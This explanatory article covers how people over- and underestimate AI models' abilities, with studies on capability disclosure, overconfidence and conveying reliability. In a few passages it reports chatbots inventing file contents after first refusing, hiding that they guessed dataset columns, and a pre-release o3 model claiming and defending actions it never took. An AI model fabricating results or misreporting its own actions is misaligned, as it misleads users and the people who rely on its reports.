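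The chatbot sometimes refused a request at first, then made up an answer when the user kept asking. One user repeatedly asked it to show the contents of a file on their computer. It first explained that it had no access to the file, but eventually invented some contents.

An invented detail could also lead a user to look for the wrong problem. When someone asked for a program to read a weather dataset at a web address, the chatbot guessed the names of the columns. The program failed, and the chatbot told the user to check that the dataset contained those columns, without revealing that it had never seen the data.

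People were more likely to repeat requests that the chatbot could fake, such as those for web access. The researchers used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for users. Of the 144 addresses with a request for web access, 26 (18%) had one in more than one conversation, compared with none of the 62 with a request for non-text output. People may stop asking once they see that something doesn't work. But some users who met a plain refusal may have given up on the chatbot altogether, which would produce the same pattern.

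#### What these records can't show

The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Many assistants can now search the web, run code and make images, so several of the requests in the table would be reasonable today. Assistants have continued to invent actions, however. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the research group Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and defended those claims when users challenged it.

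The counts don't measure how common these beliefs were. The automatic screening will have missed some cases, and some users may have been testing the chatbot or pasting in a whole homework assignment without considering which parts it could do.

The method is also much better at finding overestimates than underestimates. If a user asks a chatbot without web access to read a web page, the request itself reveals the mistake, but the secretary's request for a formula contains no such clue. A study of this kind can therefore find hundreds of people who seem to expect too much, yet provide almost no evidence of how many expect too little.

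### Why an assistant can be wrong about itself

An assistant may give a wrong answer when a user asks what it can do. In one WildChat conversation, a user wanted to compare two files stored online, and the chatbot asked the user to attach them. When the user asked how, it replied that it could not receive files.

An assistant's abilities depend on the product as well as the model. The same model can have web access in one product and none in another, and a company can add or remove a tool without retraining the model. Unless the product gives the model an up-to-date description of its tools, the model's account of them is partly a guess.

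Models also misjudge how well they will do on a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most tended to give higher estimates for tasks they were more likely to solve. Anthropic's more capable models were less overconfident than its weaker ones, but OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no such trend.

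In another experiment, models were offered nine programming jobs in a row and could accept or decline each one, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. All the models still overestimated their chances of success after seeing their own failures, though their choices were sensible given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless grew more cautious, accepted only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

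Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models longer programming tasks and asked them for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. An assistant's confidence halfway through a long job may therefore be no more reliable than at the start.

These models are no longer the latest. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. They also didn't compare the models with people on the same tasks. In other work they cite, models predicted their own success on trivia questions about as well as people did, or better.

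AI agents can also misjudge when they need a tool. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models that reason before answering were better at judging this than models that don't, but even Google's Gemini models, the strongest at combining reasoning with tools, did poorly on tasks that needed no tool. *KnowRL* (2025) trains models to tell tasks they can do from tasks they can't, which improved their accuracy by up to 28%. The training rewards consistency, though, so it could also reinforce a mistake the model makes repeatedly.

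An overconfident assistant will sometimes offer to do things it can't do well. If the secretary accepts an offer to merge the lists and the merge fails, they may decide that the assistant can't handle files and refuse the next offer, even after the assistant improves. Developers could reduce this risk by testing which kinds of offer usually succeed, instead of relying on the model's own judgment.

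### Showing people what they can ask for

Nicole Yankelovich pointed out in *How do users know what to say?* (1996) that a speech-only interface hides what a program can and cannot do. Designers can have the interface read the options aloud or let users ask for them.

In *What Can I Say?*, Kirschthaler, Porcheron and Fischer compared these approaches by having people order takeaway food three times through a voice interface. The interface read out the options at every stage the first way, gave them only on request the second way, and offered no help the third way. According to Horizon CDT's *Supporting discoverability in voice interfaces* (2020), people made fewer errors, completed more stages and gave higher usability ratings with either kind of help than with none. They also ordered faster when they heard the options automatically than when they had no help, even though the prompts took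 longer. Participants thought they would prefer to ask for the options if they used the interface often.

Everyone in this experiment already knew they were ordering food and only needed to find out what to say next, whereas the secretary doesn't know that the larger task exists. A "What can I say?" command would be less useful to the secretary, because people seldom ask for more options when they think they have seen them all. Horizon CDT treats the discovery of new features as a separate, unsolved problem, and notes that smart-speaker companies had to announce new features by email.

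#### Suggestions that depend on the task

An interface can make a long list of abilities manageable by showing only the ones that apply to what the user is doing. *Discovering Natural Language Commands in Multimodal Interfaces* (2019) describes a touch- and speech-controlled image editor that displayed example commands relevant to the user's current work. Similarly, an assistant could suggest a merge when someone attaches two lists. But a secretary who thinks the assistant only writes text won't attach anything, so it would have to suggest the merge in response to the words "duplicate names".

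*Mental Models*, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), also recommends introducing a feature when it becomes relevant instead of in a long opening list. It advises designers to tell new users what the product can't do, avoid promising "AI magic", and suggest something easy to undo as a first experiment. When a feature changes noticeably, it advises them to consider reintroducing it to existing users. A message such as "This assistant can now edit spreadsheets" would correct users who still believe it can't because that was true a year ago.

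Google PAIR also warns against leaving users with no way forward when a feature fails. If an assistant says only "I can't open that link", the user learns about a limit but may decide the assistant can't help with web pages at all. Adding "Paste the text here and I'll summarise it" makes that conclusion less likely. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result, but it matches what some WildChat users worked out for themselves.

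Some newer evidence suggests that an interface can change what people ask for. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received feedback on their request patterns handed less of their work to an AI assistant. Rewarding people differently for different levels of help reduced their overall use of the assistant but did not improve how they used it. The feedback was meant to protect learners' skills, so it encouraged them to ask for less. A message such as "You've asked for five formulas for this list, and I can also edit the list itself" might encourage the secretary to ask for more, but that would need its own test.

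### Telling people how often an assistant fails

People who learn about an ability also need some idea of how reliable it is. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested ways of conveying this, using an email assistant that highlighted meeting proposals. People expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so they built it to be right only 50% of the time. They gave users a dial showing the true accuracy, a few examples of the assistant's decisions, or a slider that let them make it highlight more or fewer proposals.

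In the first experiment, people who saw the dial expected the assistant to be 68% accurate, compared with 79% among those who did not. The dial made expectations more realistic, but people who had just read the correct figure still expected the assistant to do much better.

In the second experiment, 325 people each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Both versions were right half the time, but one missed eight requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two and raised eight. People judged the version that missed more requests to be 58% accurate and the one with more false alarms to be 71% accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this is because people can ignore an unnecessary highlight but have to schedule a missed meeting by hand.

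Lowering people's expectations beforehand made them more willing to accept the version of the assistant that missed requests, raising its average rating from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. It made no clear difference to their opinion of the other version, or to how quickly and accurately they handled the emails.

The preference for false alarms is mildly encouraging for assistants that make offers, since an unneeded offer is also easy to ignore. But these participants had to read every email, so they could see when the assistant had missed something, whereas the secretary would not notice if the assistant failed to make an offer.

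### Explaining how an assistant works

Rismani and colleagues found that people who had watched a video on how a writing assistant works made more errors in their cover letters than people who had learned only how to use it. The difference was moderate, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A short quiz showed that the video had improved people's understanding, which the researchers had expected to make them better at catching the assistant's mistakes.

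Two in every five of the assistant's suggestions contained a planted error. People who had seen the explanation accepted more of these faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, so the explanation seems to have made them less careful with errors, although this analysis was exploratory. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they asked for suggestions or edited them, and their letters were about equally relevant, fluent and suitable in tone.

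Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent. Viewers also learned from the video that the system filtered its suggestions before displaying them, so they may have assumed it had removed the bad ones. Other differences between the groups make the result less certain. The explanatory video was more than twice as long, and 42% of the people who saw it were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no clear sign that language explained the result, but the study was too small to rule this out.

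In interviews, participants in both groups said they felt in control because they could choose when to ask for a suggestion and could reject or change it. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend improving these controls and showing cues about quality beside each suggestion, rather than giving people a longer explanation of how the system works.

### What to tell the secretary

The secretary needs to know that the assistant can merge the lists and how far to trust the result. Their belief about what the assistant can do affects what they ask for, and their trust in the result affects how carefully they check it. General praise for the assistant could raise both, and a general warning about mistakes could lower them. Information about one particular task can make the secretary more confident that the assistant can do it without making them trust the result too much, especially if the information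 includes a way to check the result.

After supplying the formula, for example, the assistant could add, "I can also merge the two lists into a new file. I'd match people by email address and list any entries I wasn't sure about." The secretary would learn that a merge is possible, where it might go wrong and which entries to check, without needing to know how a language model works. Such a message avoids the main weaknesses of a long list, a bare accuracy figure and a technical explanation, but none of these experiments tested whether it leads people both to ask for larger tasks and to catch more mistakes.

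Some of this information should come from the product's software instead of the model's replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest icons or a standard summary of an assistant's features. They think that showing which common features are missing may matter most, because people tend to overestimate automated assistants. The secretary, though, would benefit more from seeing "Edits spreadsheets" among the available features. The software could also keep a record of the files and web pages the assistant has opened. A user who doubts a summary of a web page could then check whether the assistant opened the page, without asking the model that wrote the summary.

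Users can correct their beliefs most easily when they can judge the result themselves, as the WildChat users could when no picture appeared. A rough draft of a few merged rows would give the secretary a similar chance. Someone who asks an assistant to interpret a contract may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the product should give them something they can check, such as the exact clause behind each conclusion, before encouraging them to hand over more work.
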